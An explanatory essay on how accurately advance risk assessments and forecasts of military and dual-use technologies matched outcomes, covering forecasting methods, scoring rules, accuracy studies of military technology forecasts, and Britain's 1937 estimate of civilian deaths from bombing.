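# How Well Advance Risk Assessments of Military and Dual-Use Technologies Predicted What Happened

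## What an advance risk assessment is, and the methods used

An advance risk assessment is a dated statement, made before anyone knows the outcome, of what harm a technology may do, how it would happen, and how likely or how large it is. Governments, armed forces and scientists have written such assessments of bombers, missiles, computer networks and pathogens. Many concern dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful or military uses. For example, methods for studying a virus may also help someone make it more dangerous.

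An assessment can measure a danger correctly and still fail to prevent it if it makes wrong assumptions about who will use the technology, where, against whom and for how long. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army test-fired samples of a rocket that scatters hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions, and found that between 2 and 23 percent of them, depending on the production lot, did not explode on impact. Unexploded American submunitions of several types then killed at least 25 American troops in the war, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Army had expected to fight the Soviet Union from defensive positions in Europe, where its soldiers would not enter the ground they had bombarded, but in Iraq and Kuwait they did enter it.

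### Capability, possible harm and probable harm

When people argue about a new technology, they often conflate three claims: what it will be able to do, what harm it could do, and what harm it will probably do.

A claim of the first sort is a capability forecast. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of forecasting methods for the US military, defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread of a useful machine, material or technique. This definition does not include harm, so a forecaster could correctly predict a drone's range and price without predicting whom it would kill.

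The standard vocabulary for the other two claims comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, by two engineers, Kaplan and Garrick (1981). They reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), where s is the scenario, p its probability and x the damage it would do. The risk is the whole set of triplets. Without the probabilities, the remaining pairs (s, x) describe a hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much smaller in a liner than in a rowboat.

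Many warnings about weapons only state a hazard. "An attacker could black out a city" gives a scenario and a consequence but no probability, so no number of years without such an attack can refute it. Such a warning may still be useful, because someone has to notice a danger before anyone can estimate how likely it is. But a reader who treats it as a forecast is unknowingly assuming a probability the warning doesn't give.

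Kaplan and Garrick also object to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. A guaranteed loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives both equal one expected death, but hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick prefer the full curve, which shows the probability of suffering at least each level of damage.

Kaplan and Garrick separate frequency, the measurable result of repeated trials, from probability, a degree of belief that can apply even to an event that has never happened. They calibrate probability by frequency. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would feel, when drawing blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, that the number will be 632 or lower. You can then apply the same scale to a war or an epidemic. Whether a single event happens proves little about the probability assigned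 to it, but a scoring rule can check a long run of such probabilities against outcomes.

Safeguards reduce risk, and awareness is one of them. A driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk from it. This makes an assessment harder to judge later, because a published warning may lead people to avert the harm, which makes the warning look false. Because of this prevention effect, the absence of harm does not by itself discredit the person who gave the warning.

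Professionals use "risk assessment" to mean a process with three steps, which *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) takes from the international standard ISO 31000. Assessors identify risks and their sources, analyze the risks' causes, consequences and likelihood, and then evaluate whether the risks are acceptable. The first step identifies hazards, only the second produces probabilities, and the third depends on the values of whoever decides.

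### The methods

Extrapolation uses past measurements, such as computer speeds in Moore's law or deaths per ton of bombs dropped, to estimate a figure for a later date or a larger scale. It assumes that the forces behind the past trend will continue, and the National Research Council warns that extrapolation becomes harder when those forces change. One refinement fits an S-shaped curve, because a technology's growth slows as it matures or saturates its market. Companies commission such work for product planning and governments for defence. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon's research directorate and the Defense Intelligence Agency sponsored the council's survey after adversaries surprised US forces with technologies not usually associated with weapons.

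Testing relies on trials of the weapon instead of past records. Testers try a sample under set conditions and measure how often it succeeds or fails. In an acceptance test, the army fires a few rounds from each production lot before it takes delivery of the rest. Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that test data are more useful the more closely the tested part and its surroundings resemble the real ones. For example, GAO found that the US Army heated or chilled some rockets before firing them, but did not try artillery shells at extreme temperatures in their acceptance tests. The buyer of a weapon normally commissions its tests, often through the same office that manages its development.

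When a trial would be too dangerous or expensive, engineers can use drawings, physical laws and knowledge of how operators behave to work out how a system could fail. One approach to this engineering analysis compares the load a structure may face with its capacity to bear it. Another, which Koessler and Schuett call system-theoretic process analysis, starts from an accident and works backwards to how each control might not have its intended effect. The output is often a list of weak points with no probabilities attached. Developers and purchasers commission most of these analyses, but an outside scientist with enough published data can also do one, which makes this one of the few methods open to critics of a secret programme.

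Probabilistic risk analysis puts numbers on that reasoning. The analyst breaks an accident into a chain of events, estimates the probability of each, and combines them by the rule p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). The second factor is the difficult one. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. If a flood that stops one pump tends to stop the other, so that the second fails half the time when the first does, both fail once in 200 demands, fifty times as often. According to Paté-Cornell, the estimates come from operating statistics, data on similar equipment elsewhere, tests, models and expert opinion. The designers of the first nuclear power stations, for instance, drew on the US Navy's experience with submarine reactors. The analysis produces a probability distribution of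 losses, and its usual users are regulators and operators of costly systems such as nuclear plants and spacecraft.

Critics of the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a famous early risk assessment, pointed out that the list of possible accidents is endless, so any finite analysis will omit the scenarios nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this limit but reply that it applies equally to any alternative to a reactor. They propose adding a category, "other", for the omitted scenarios and giving it its own probability. Analysts always have one piece of evidence about this category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. This is a real improvement for assessing a machine that has been in service for decades, but analysts learn very little from the absence of surprises when no one has used the weapon they are assessing.

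Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities or judgements by a set procedure. It draws on whatever they know, including things no data set contains, and produces a range of opinion or a single pooled figure. According to the National Research Council, ordinary committees do this badly because a forceful member can sway the rest and open discussion encourages conformity. The RAND Corporation, founded in the late 1940s to assist the US Air Force, devised the Delphi method to avoid these problems. Participants answer a questionnaire and give their reasons, the organisers return an anonymous summary, and everyone may then revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle or a fixed number of rounds has passed, and the median is taken as the group's answer. Some researchers object that the push for consensus suppresses valuable information. This is plausible,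 because a lone dissenter with relevant knowledge barely moves a median. Governments and firms commission Delphi studies partly because they are quick and cheap.

Scenarios are stories about alternative futures, built from assumptions about people, states and machines. Planners examine the sequence of events in each story for dangers. Herman Kahn made scenarios a formal tool at RAND while thinking through nuclear deterrence, and he often began with a surprise-free future and then departed from it. Backcasting is a related technique in which planners start with an outcome and trace the paths back to the present, looking for signs to watch for. Exercises and war games add live players whose choices shape what happens, so they are useful where human judgement decides how a technology enters use. Armed forces have traditionally sponsored them. A scenario has no probability attached, and it can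 mislead because adding detail makes a story easier to picture but also less likely, by the multiplication rule above.

Forecasting by analogy uses the histories of earlier technologies to predict a new one's course, on the assumption that it will be similar. Anyone can find a precedent to suit a conclusion, so cases should be chosen systematically. The National Research Council describes a procedure by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. An administrator defines the situation and picks at least five experts, who list every comparable case they can think of and rate how similar each one is. The administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed beforehand, such as adopting the outcome of the closest match. Policy studies tend to follow a less strict procedure. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares artificial intelligence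 with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how those technologies are governed. These cases are useful for testing such proposals, but they are a poor sample for estimating how often new technologies do harm. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded the study, and ministries and international bodies are also likely to commission this kind of work.

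In a legal review, unlike in all of these other methods, reviewers decide whether a weapon is lawful. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". According to *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reviewers examine a technical description, performance data, and evidence about effects on health and the environment. They must also consider how the weapon is expected to be used. They can find it unlawful altogether, or lawful subject to restrictions, but neither finding includes an estimate of how many people it will hurt. The state that wants the weapon reviews it, usually inside its defence ministry. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence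 and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. The United States, which has not joined, conducts them as a matter of policy.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these methods face a problem of timing that the British historian of science David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, a society must know about them while it can still change the technology, and Collingridge held that this seldom happens. Early on, change is easy, but no one can foresee the effects well enough to justify it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the motor car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered it, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution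 or the lead in petrol. Once everyone could see these, other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. The Army had the same problem on a small scale with its rockets. When it understood the dud problem, it judged the existing stock too expensive to improve.

Collingridge thought that early prediction must fail, so societies should stop relying on it and prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little cost. They should keep several options open and favour many small units over a few large ones. Croy (1996) argues in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that following this advice itself requires some foresight. Flexibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be. A planner in 1908 who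 could not foresee air pollution could not have priced a system for monitoring it. Croy thinks predictability is a matter of degree. For example, the effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* helps to show where foresight is likely to be better or worse. A new technology may do harm by a familiar mechanism. A novel factory process, for example, still emits known chemicals, and "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Complex systems such as airliners and nuclear plants are harder to analyse, but regulators can build caution into a small number of sites and standard designs. Foresight is difficult when the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, when the technology's capabilities are vague and wide-ranging, or when the harm depends on how people respond.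 Weapons nearly always belong in the last group, even when their physics is familiar, because an engineer can calculate what a bomb does to a building but has to guess who will be inside and whether the enemy will move.

### What assessors stand to gain

Most assessors have a stake in the result. A programme office, the team that develops and buys a weapon, depends on the programme's survival, and a bad finding can mean delay, redesign or cancellation. The office may also set the standard the weapon is judged against. In the Army's case, the office that developed the rocket set the 5 percent goal for duds, and GAO found no firm requirement behind it. When evidence is uncertain, an interested party can reach a reassuring finding without lying, by settling each doubt in its own favour. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports a similar argument about fisheries, that political pressure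 favours optimistic estimates of how large a catch the stock can bear, which leads to overfishing.

Other organisations benefit more from a grave assessment than a mild one, such as agencies seeking money to counter a threat, companies selling protection against it, and campaign groups that need public attention. Officials also have a reason to err towards warning, because they may lose their posts if they fail to warn of an attack, but can credit their own precautions if they warn of one that never comes. A defence ministry may therefore underestimate the risks of its own weapons and overestimate those of the enemy's.

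Paté-Cornell notes that some individual experts also shade their judgements to fit the decision they would prefer. She advises consulting several specialists, and only on the parts of a problem where they have real experience. Green and Armstrong would accept experts with opposing biases if unbiased ones are lacking. A motive does not show that an assessment is wrong, since a programme office may have a safe weapon and a campaigner may have found a real danger. But a reader who knows the motive can start by checking the assumed conditions of use and the omitted scenarios in a reassuring assessment, or whether anyone has given a probability in an alarming one.

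## How to score an old forecast, and what earlier scoring studies found

An assessor's motives can suggest where to look for errors, but finding them requires comparing the assessment with what happened. Few forecasters make that comparison easy. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, who made scenarios a formal tool at RAND, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. One, used below to show how scoring works, was "inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based BMD" (ballistic missile defence). Muehlhauser (2016) examined the list in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* to learn how far a grant-maker could rely on such predictions.

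### The procedure and the score sheet

The scorer first records the forecast's original wording and its date. Only that wording counts, because forecasters may later restate their predictions in a more flattering form. In this case, it is a line published in 1967 with a deadline of 2000.

The scorer then splits the text into claims that can be true or false on their own. Kahn and Wiener's line contains three: engineers would build a ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, it would be cheap, and it would work reasonably well.

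The next step is to decide what would count as the event, before looking up the outcome. For example, "inexpensive" could mean cheaper than the missiles the system stops, and "reasonably effective" could mean stopping half of them or nine in ten. If the text is unclear, the scorer can list every sensible reading and check whether the forecast gets the same score under each. Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming judges in advance. Muehlhauser gives an example in a later review of long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The forecasting website Metaculus asked whether two companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" for a disputed energy technology by the end of 2018. It named two people to settle the question, and three physicists in case they disagreed.

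Evidence of the outcome should come from a source independent of the forecaster. An agency that builds missile defences should not be the only source on whether they work. Even independent records may not measure exactly what was forecast. A 1967 forecast put the United States population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

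Finally, the scorer fills in the score sheet, which consists of six questions.

| Question | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | The predicted harm was the main one | It occurred, but another harm was worse | It did not occur |
| Cause | The harm came about as described | Some links in the chain of events were as described | It came about in another way |
| Size or probability | Within a factor of two | Within a factor of ten | Further off |
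| Timing | Within the stated period | Outside it by up to 30 percent of the forecast's time span | Further outside, or never |
| Conditions of use | Users, places, targets and duration were as assumed | Some were as assumed | They differed in a way that changed the harm |
| Did anyone act on it? | Yes, in time to matter | Late, or only in part | No |

A fourth grade, "not addressed", is for questions on which the assessor made no claim. For example, a lawyer who finds a weapon lawful without estimating casualties has not made a wrong casualty forecast. The cut-offs in the table are conventions that a scorer may change, but only before seeing the result.

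Adding the six grades into a total would be a mistake, because one wrong assumption can make the accurate parts of a forecast useless. The US Army had measured how many of its submunitions failed to explode, but it was wrong about where its own soldiers would walk, so the measurement was no use to them.

The third question covers both amounts and probabilities. The grades in the table work for an amount, such as the 1937 forecast of civilian deaths from bombing, but not for a probability, such as those weapons experts gave in a 2005 survey about mass-casualty attacks. A single event either happens or doesn't, and neither result is within a factor of two of 30 percent. If the event has not happened, the predicted kind of harm and its cause can't be checked yet either.

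### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. For N forecasts it is

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose an expert gives a 30 percent chance of a certain attack within ten years, and no attack comes. The score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. A colleague who said 50 percent scores 0.25, and one who said 10 percent scores 0.01. Had the attack come, the three would have scored 0.49, 0.25 and 0.81.

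Ten quiet years are only weak evidence that 30 percent was too high. The probability of a quiet decade was 70 percent if that figure was right, and 90 percent if the true figure was 10 percent. The outcome is only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, times as probable on the lower figure. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about 56 to 44.

Many forecasts together are much more informative than one, provided the events are unrelated. When an expert gives each of ten such events a 30 percent chance and none happens, the probability of that result is about 3 percent (0.7 to the tenth power) if the forecasts were right, against 35 percent if each event really had a 10 percent chance. If ten experts all give a probability for the same attack, there is only one outcome to score them against.

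The Brier score is also what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose that events of some kind happen 30 percent of the time. A forecaster who always says 30 percent will average 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), while one who always says 10 percent, or always says 50 percent, will average 0.25. According to Open Philanthropy's review, some long-range studies used scoring rules that are not proper.

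Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin tosses by saying 50 percent every time. Comparing the Brier scores of people who forecast different things is misleading for a similar reason. Weather forecasters have plenty of data and may score better than people who forecast rare disasters without being more skilful.

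Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred predictions was poorly calibrated. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on it, but when Albright (2002) asked eight experts to judge the predictions, the panel found about 45 percent of them accurate. If each prediction had carried a probability of 90 percent, the Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50 percent to every prediction. Untrained people answering general-knowledge questions are right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure. Muehlhauser rejects the more charitable reading that Kahn and Wiener meant something weaker than a forecast. They followed the hundred with 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of between one in six and five in six, so they must have thought the first hundred were likelier than that.

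### How scoring goes wrong

Hindsight bias is the hardest error to avoid, because a scorer who knows the outcome tends to find it in the old text. A vague sentence from 1990 about "unmanned systems" looks like a prediction of today's drones to someone who has seen them. Knowing the outcome also makes a missed danger look obvious, so honest assessors look foolish for missing it. Defining the event before scoring helps, and giving that definition to someone who has not read the forecast helps more.

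Another mistake is to argue from famous examples. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott 2019) opens with two well-known failures. Vannevar Bush, an architect of American science policy, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years, and Thomas Watson of IBM is said to have foreseen a world market for perhaps five computers. There are also famous examples in forecasting's favor, such as Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014, which the press celebrated when that year came. None of these examples gives a success rate, because nobody has counted the forecasts left out. A scorer should score a complete list of forecasts or a sample chosen by a rule.

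A vaguely worded forecast can't be shown to be wrong. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 with one from 1964: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988". Nobody can check the second without knowing how accurate a forecast must be to count as "reliable". Words such as "likely" and "possibly" cause the same problem, because different people use them for very different probabilities.

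The score sheet includes a question about action because of the prevention effect. If officials acted on a warning and their measures could plausibly have averted the harm, the absence of harm doesn't show whether the warning was right or wrong. The best evidence, where it exists, comes from a comparable country or army that did nothing.

Finally, some harms go uncounted. If nobody records the civilians a weapon kills, a forecast of few civilian deaths will look accurate. For instance, the figure of at least 25 American troops killed by unexploded submunitions in the Gulf War excludes all Iraqis and Kuwaitis. A scorer therefore needs to check who collected the casualty data and which victims they counted.

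### The 76 percent figure

After the Soviet Union collapsed, some American writers tried to imagine war in 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, checked their predictions in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They searched works published between 1990 and 2000 and kept five sources: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army project on future war, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They drew 81 statements from these sources, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

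Ten senior Army scientists, all civilians with doctorates, then judged the statements in their own fields on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They made 637 assessments, at least four for each statement. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into operational use, even experimentally. The system did not have to be widely adopted, because armies often don't buy new systems until there is a war.

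The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also give two more generous figures. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81 percent) were at least half true, and 72 (89 percent) pointed to a field in which research had advanced and investment continued. The last figure deserves little weight. It counts forecasts as successes even when nobody has finished the technology, and laboratories may be investing in a field partly because forecasters recommended it.

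Forecasts about information technologies were much more accurate than those about physical ones. The 38 statements about sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 if half-true statements count as failures). Predictions about weapons that strike targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50, partly because the forecasters contradicted each other. The novelist expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. Forecasters also contradicted each other about lasers, so at least two of the nine statements in the category had to be wrong.

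Kott and Perconti repeated their conclusion for NATO officials in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), putting accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". The NATO Defense College published that paper and a less confident one, *Betting on blue*, in which Connable (2026) argues that forecasters of land warfare lack adequate evidence and that NATO may therefore buy the wrong things, even for use against Russia. The two papers are compatible because forecasters can know what a weapon will do and still have poor data on how ground battles go.

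Kott and Perconti had little choice but to leave out statements too vague to judge, so the 76 percent figure covers only forecasts that were clear enough to check, which many warnings are not. They also removed caveats, so that "X may be available if research on Z succeeds" became "X will be available". This probably lowered the score by turning cautious statements into flat ones. It also discarded the only evidence of how confident the forecasters had been, so nobody can use these data to measure calibration.

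A more serious limitation, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count the technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. A forecaster who made one safe prediction that came true and missed everything else would score 100 percent. This matters to a defence ministry because the missed technologies may be the dangerous ones.

The study did not score harm. It excluded nuclear, chemical and biological warfare and strategic questions, and the remaining statements concern what machines would be able to do. On the score sheet, nearly all 81 statements would receive "not addressed" for everything except timing. The study is good evidence that informed people can often predict which weapons are coming, but it is not evidence that they can predict whom those weapons will hurt.

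### Why other studies report lower figures

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found much lower success rates. According to Kott and Perconti, the rate was 38 to 39 percent for forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for those that looked 11 or more years ahead.

Most of the gap comes from the definition of success. Fye et al. counted a forecast as successful if it missed the actual year of the event by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's time span. For example, a 1990 forecast that a weapon will appear in 2010 spans 20 years, so the weapon must appear between 2004 and 2016. If it appears in 1998, Fye et al. would record a failure, but Kott and Perconti would record a success because the weapon exists by 2010. If it appears in 2014, Fye et al. would record a success and Kott and Perconti a failure.

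A forecast's time span also affects the two tests differently. A longer span gives a predicted technology more time to appear, but it also leaves more room for error in predicting when it will first appear. Long-range forecasts did poorly on timing even when the allowed error grew with the span. Other findings by Fye et al. fit this explanation. Expert judgement produced the largest number of predicted events that eventually happened, whereas quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were better at predicting when. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the method and the time span made a statistically significant difference. The samples also differ, since Fye et al. discarded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, and Kott and Perconti wanted only forecasts of 20 years or more.

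Albright's panel rated each of Kahn and Wiener's predictions from 1 ("Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted an average of 2 or lower as accurate. This scale mixes whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was. The missile-defence prediction received one of the four worst ratings, alongside human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. "Pervasive business use of computers" received one of the best.

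Albright found the same divide that Kott and Perconti found later. About 80 percent of the predictions on computers and communication were correct, but in every other field fewer than about half were. He attributes this to computers already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967 and continuing to do so. If he is right, the trend explains the success more than the forecasters' skill does, and similar accuracy should not be expected for weapons that lack such a trend.

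| Study | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | A working system exists anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76 percent |
| Fye et al. | The event occurs close to the predicted year | 38–39 percent up to ten years ahead, 14 percent beyond |
| Albright | Eight judges rate the prediction as good, on average | About 45 percent |

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concludes that it is difficult to learn much from any of these studies. Besides the vague wording and missing probabilities, he objects that they offer no convincing baseline. Without knowing how an uninformed guesser would have done, nobody can say whether 76 percent is impressive. He thinks more highly of the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise political questions with fixed answer options, which made the success rate of random guessing known in advance.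 When Muehlhauser checked the figures behind Tetlock's often-cited finding that expert accuracy declines toward chance about five years ahead, he found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Most of Tetlock's ten-year forecasts had not yet come due when he published them in 2005, so even the best-designed study did not settle how accurate long-range forecasts are.

Muehlhauser's scepticism is justified for the headline percentages. But forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about physical technology in three studies, including Fye et al., where forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. Because each study used a different test, that result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the scoring.

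### A forecaster grades himself

O'Hanlon's 2000 book, which supplied more of Kott and Perconti's statements than any other source, challenged the then-popular claim that a revolution in military affairs was under way. Of 29 technologies, he predicted revolutionary change by 2020 for two (computer hardware and software), high change for eight and moderate change for 19. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) gave each technology a revised rating. In a companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) calls the thrust of his estimates "mostly correct".

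He left 19 of the 29 ratings unchanged, or about two-thirds. A baseline forecast of "moderate" for every technology would have done better, matching 24 of his 29 revised ratings. He changed all eight of his "high" ratings, lowering seven and raising robotics to revolutionary. But a simple count of correct ratings gives jet fuel and software equal weight. The baseline would have missed the computer revolution, and a ministry would have learned nothing from a list of identical ratings.

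O'Hanlon also scored his own forecasts, and his categories left room for judgment. He defined high change as an improvement of roughly 50 to 100 percent, and reported that infrared detectors became up to 100 times more sensitive in 20 years, measured by pixels per array. Yet he kept optical and infrared sensors at "moderate" because infrared light still cannot pass through water, soil or metal. That rating is defensible, but an independent scorer could easily have chosen a different one.

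His account of his mistakes is more useful than the tally. He underestimated how far robotics would go because he studied technologies one at a time, while drones came from combining several. He also did not foresee how hard the wars after September 2001 would push the armed forces to use drones. He correctly predicted the advance of computers but not how vulnerable they would make the forces that relied on them, which he now thinks may be the most consequential development of the period. A study that checks only the predictions forecasters made would count his computer forecast as a success and miss the harm he left out.

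### Optimism about new weapons

Promoters of new weapons have a worse record than these studies might suggest. Lin (2026) argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* that the US military is often far too optimistic about new technologies in the short run. One of his main examples is the rail gun, which uses magnetic fields instead of explosive propellant and could in principle fire projectiles more than 200 nautical miles. Navy officials and contractors called it revolutionary, but its barrels wore out quickly, it fired slowly, and ships could not easily supply the power it needed. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years.

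Lin also discusses the Air Force's airborne laser and the Army's Future Combat System. A former Air Force secretary had suggested that the laser might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip, but it went into storage in 2011. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, pointed out that it would have required a fleet of 747s circling slowly inside enemy airspace. The Future Combat System, a network of light vehicles, drones and sensors, cost at least $19 billion before it was cancelled.

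Lin attributes the optimism partly to people's tendency to demand less evidence for claims they like than for claims they dislike. The military's "can-do" culture also makes it easy to dismiss warnings about engineering or cost as naysaying. Programme managers, who compete for money, may also deliberately make their predictions too optimistic, and outsiders can't tell whether a manager's optimism is sincere.

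One error he identifies, the fallacy of the last move, bears directly on risk. It is the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage because the enemy will not respond. In the early 1970s the United States began to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, and officials expected to keep their lead for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. The planners had made a mistake about conditions of use by assessing the weapon as if only one side would have it.

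These cases do not necessarily conflict with the 76 percent. Lin picked technologies for which people had made extravagant claims, and he does not say how many similar claims came true, so his examples cannot yield a failure rate. He also gives a counter-example. In 1977 congressional auditors criticised the satellite navigation system GPS because its future users had not formally established a need for it, and US forces now depend on it almost everywhere. Lin invokes Amara's law, the maxim that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Fye et al. found that predicted events were as likely to happen early as late, but Amara's law concerns effects rather than dates, and promoters of a weapon are not typical forecasters.

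Lin also uses a different test from Kott and Perconti, so their differing judgements of the same weapon can both be correct. Russia has fired hypersonic missiles in Ukraine, so a prediction that such weapons would exist by now easily passes Kott and Perconti's test. Lin counts the same missiles as a disappointment because Ukraine has intercepted many of them and the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. The technologies Lin counts as failures are also nearly all physical, the category for which the accuracy studies report the weakest results.

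Kott thinks the Army should have seen in the 1990s that the technology for the Future Combat System was decades away. O'Hanlon also doubted at the time that light, fast vehicles could replace tanks, because he saw nothing in the trends for engines or armour to support the idea, which suggests that Kott's view is not just hindsight. O'Hanlon also expected only moderate progress in electric guns by 2020, and published that forecast before the Navy's fifteen-year rail gun programme began.

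## Formulas for civilian deaths: from the 1937 bombing forecast to precision strikes

The studies above mostly scored forecasts of what machines would do. Between the world wars, British officials also tried to calculate how many people air attack would kill, and in 1937 they estimated 600,000 deaths in sixty days. German bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole of the Second World War.

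### Fifty casualties per ton

Officials extrapolated from earlier raids, multiplying the weight of bombs that an enemy might drop by fifty casualties per ton, killed and injured together. Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the official British history *Problems of Social Policy*, traced the number to the Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force (RAF), who adopted it in 1924. They took it from sixteen night raids by German aeroplanes on London in 1917 and 1918, which killed 270 people and injured 818. They estimated that the raiders had dropped 21 tons of bombs. The 1,088 casualties therefore came to about 52 per ton, which they rounded to fifty.

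Titmuss found several faults in this ratio. Another official source put the tonnage at about 24.5, which lowers the ratio to about 45. The casualties also included 130 people hit by anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt or killed in a rush to a shelter. Without those 158, and with the higher tonnage, the ratio is about 38. The sample was also small enough for a few unlucky hits to dominate it. Two raids caused more than 40 percent of the casualties, and one disaster at a printing works caused 123.

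By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the multiplier came from, but they kept applying it to each new Air Staff estimate of German tonnage. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, wanted to know what it would cost to compensate the victims of bombing. It assumed an attack lasting sixty days, with 600,000 people killed and 1,200,000 injured. Dividing the total by fifty gives the tonnage implied, which is 36,000 tons, or 600 tons a day:

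600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties

*Inflated by Air* (Corum 1998), a study for the US Air War College, reports that the RAF divided its fifty casualties per ton into 17 dead and 33 wounded. At 36,000 tons, that comes to 612,000 dead and 1,188,000 wounded, almost exactly the committee's figures.

Other departments used the same multiplier in their plans. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need 1 million to 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office expected to bury people in mass graves, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

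The Spanish Civil War gave officials a chance to check the figure. In March 1938 bombers dropped 42 tons on Barcelona and reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. The Air Raid Precautions Department calculated from this a rate of 72 casualties per ton, which it arbitrarily split into 24 dead, 24 badly injured and 24 slightly injured. Around the middle of 1939 the Home Office received data covering nearly all the bombing of Barcelona during the war. Across 730 tons of bombs, the average was 3.5 killed and 13.7 injured per ton, a total of 17.2 casualties. Titmuss could not establish from the files whether all the ministries concerned saw this figure, or what they made of it. The 17.2 figure turned out to be an excellent forecast, as London and other large British cities suffered between 15 and 20 casualties per ton in the night raids of 1940 and 1941.

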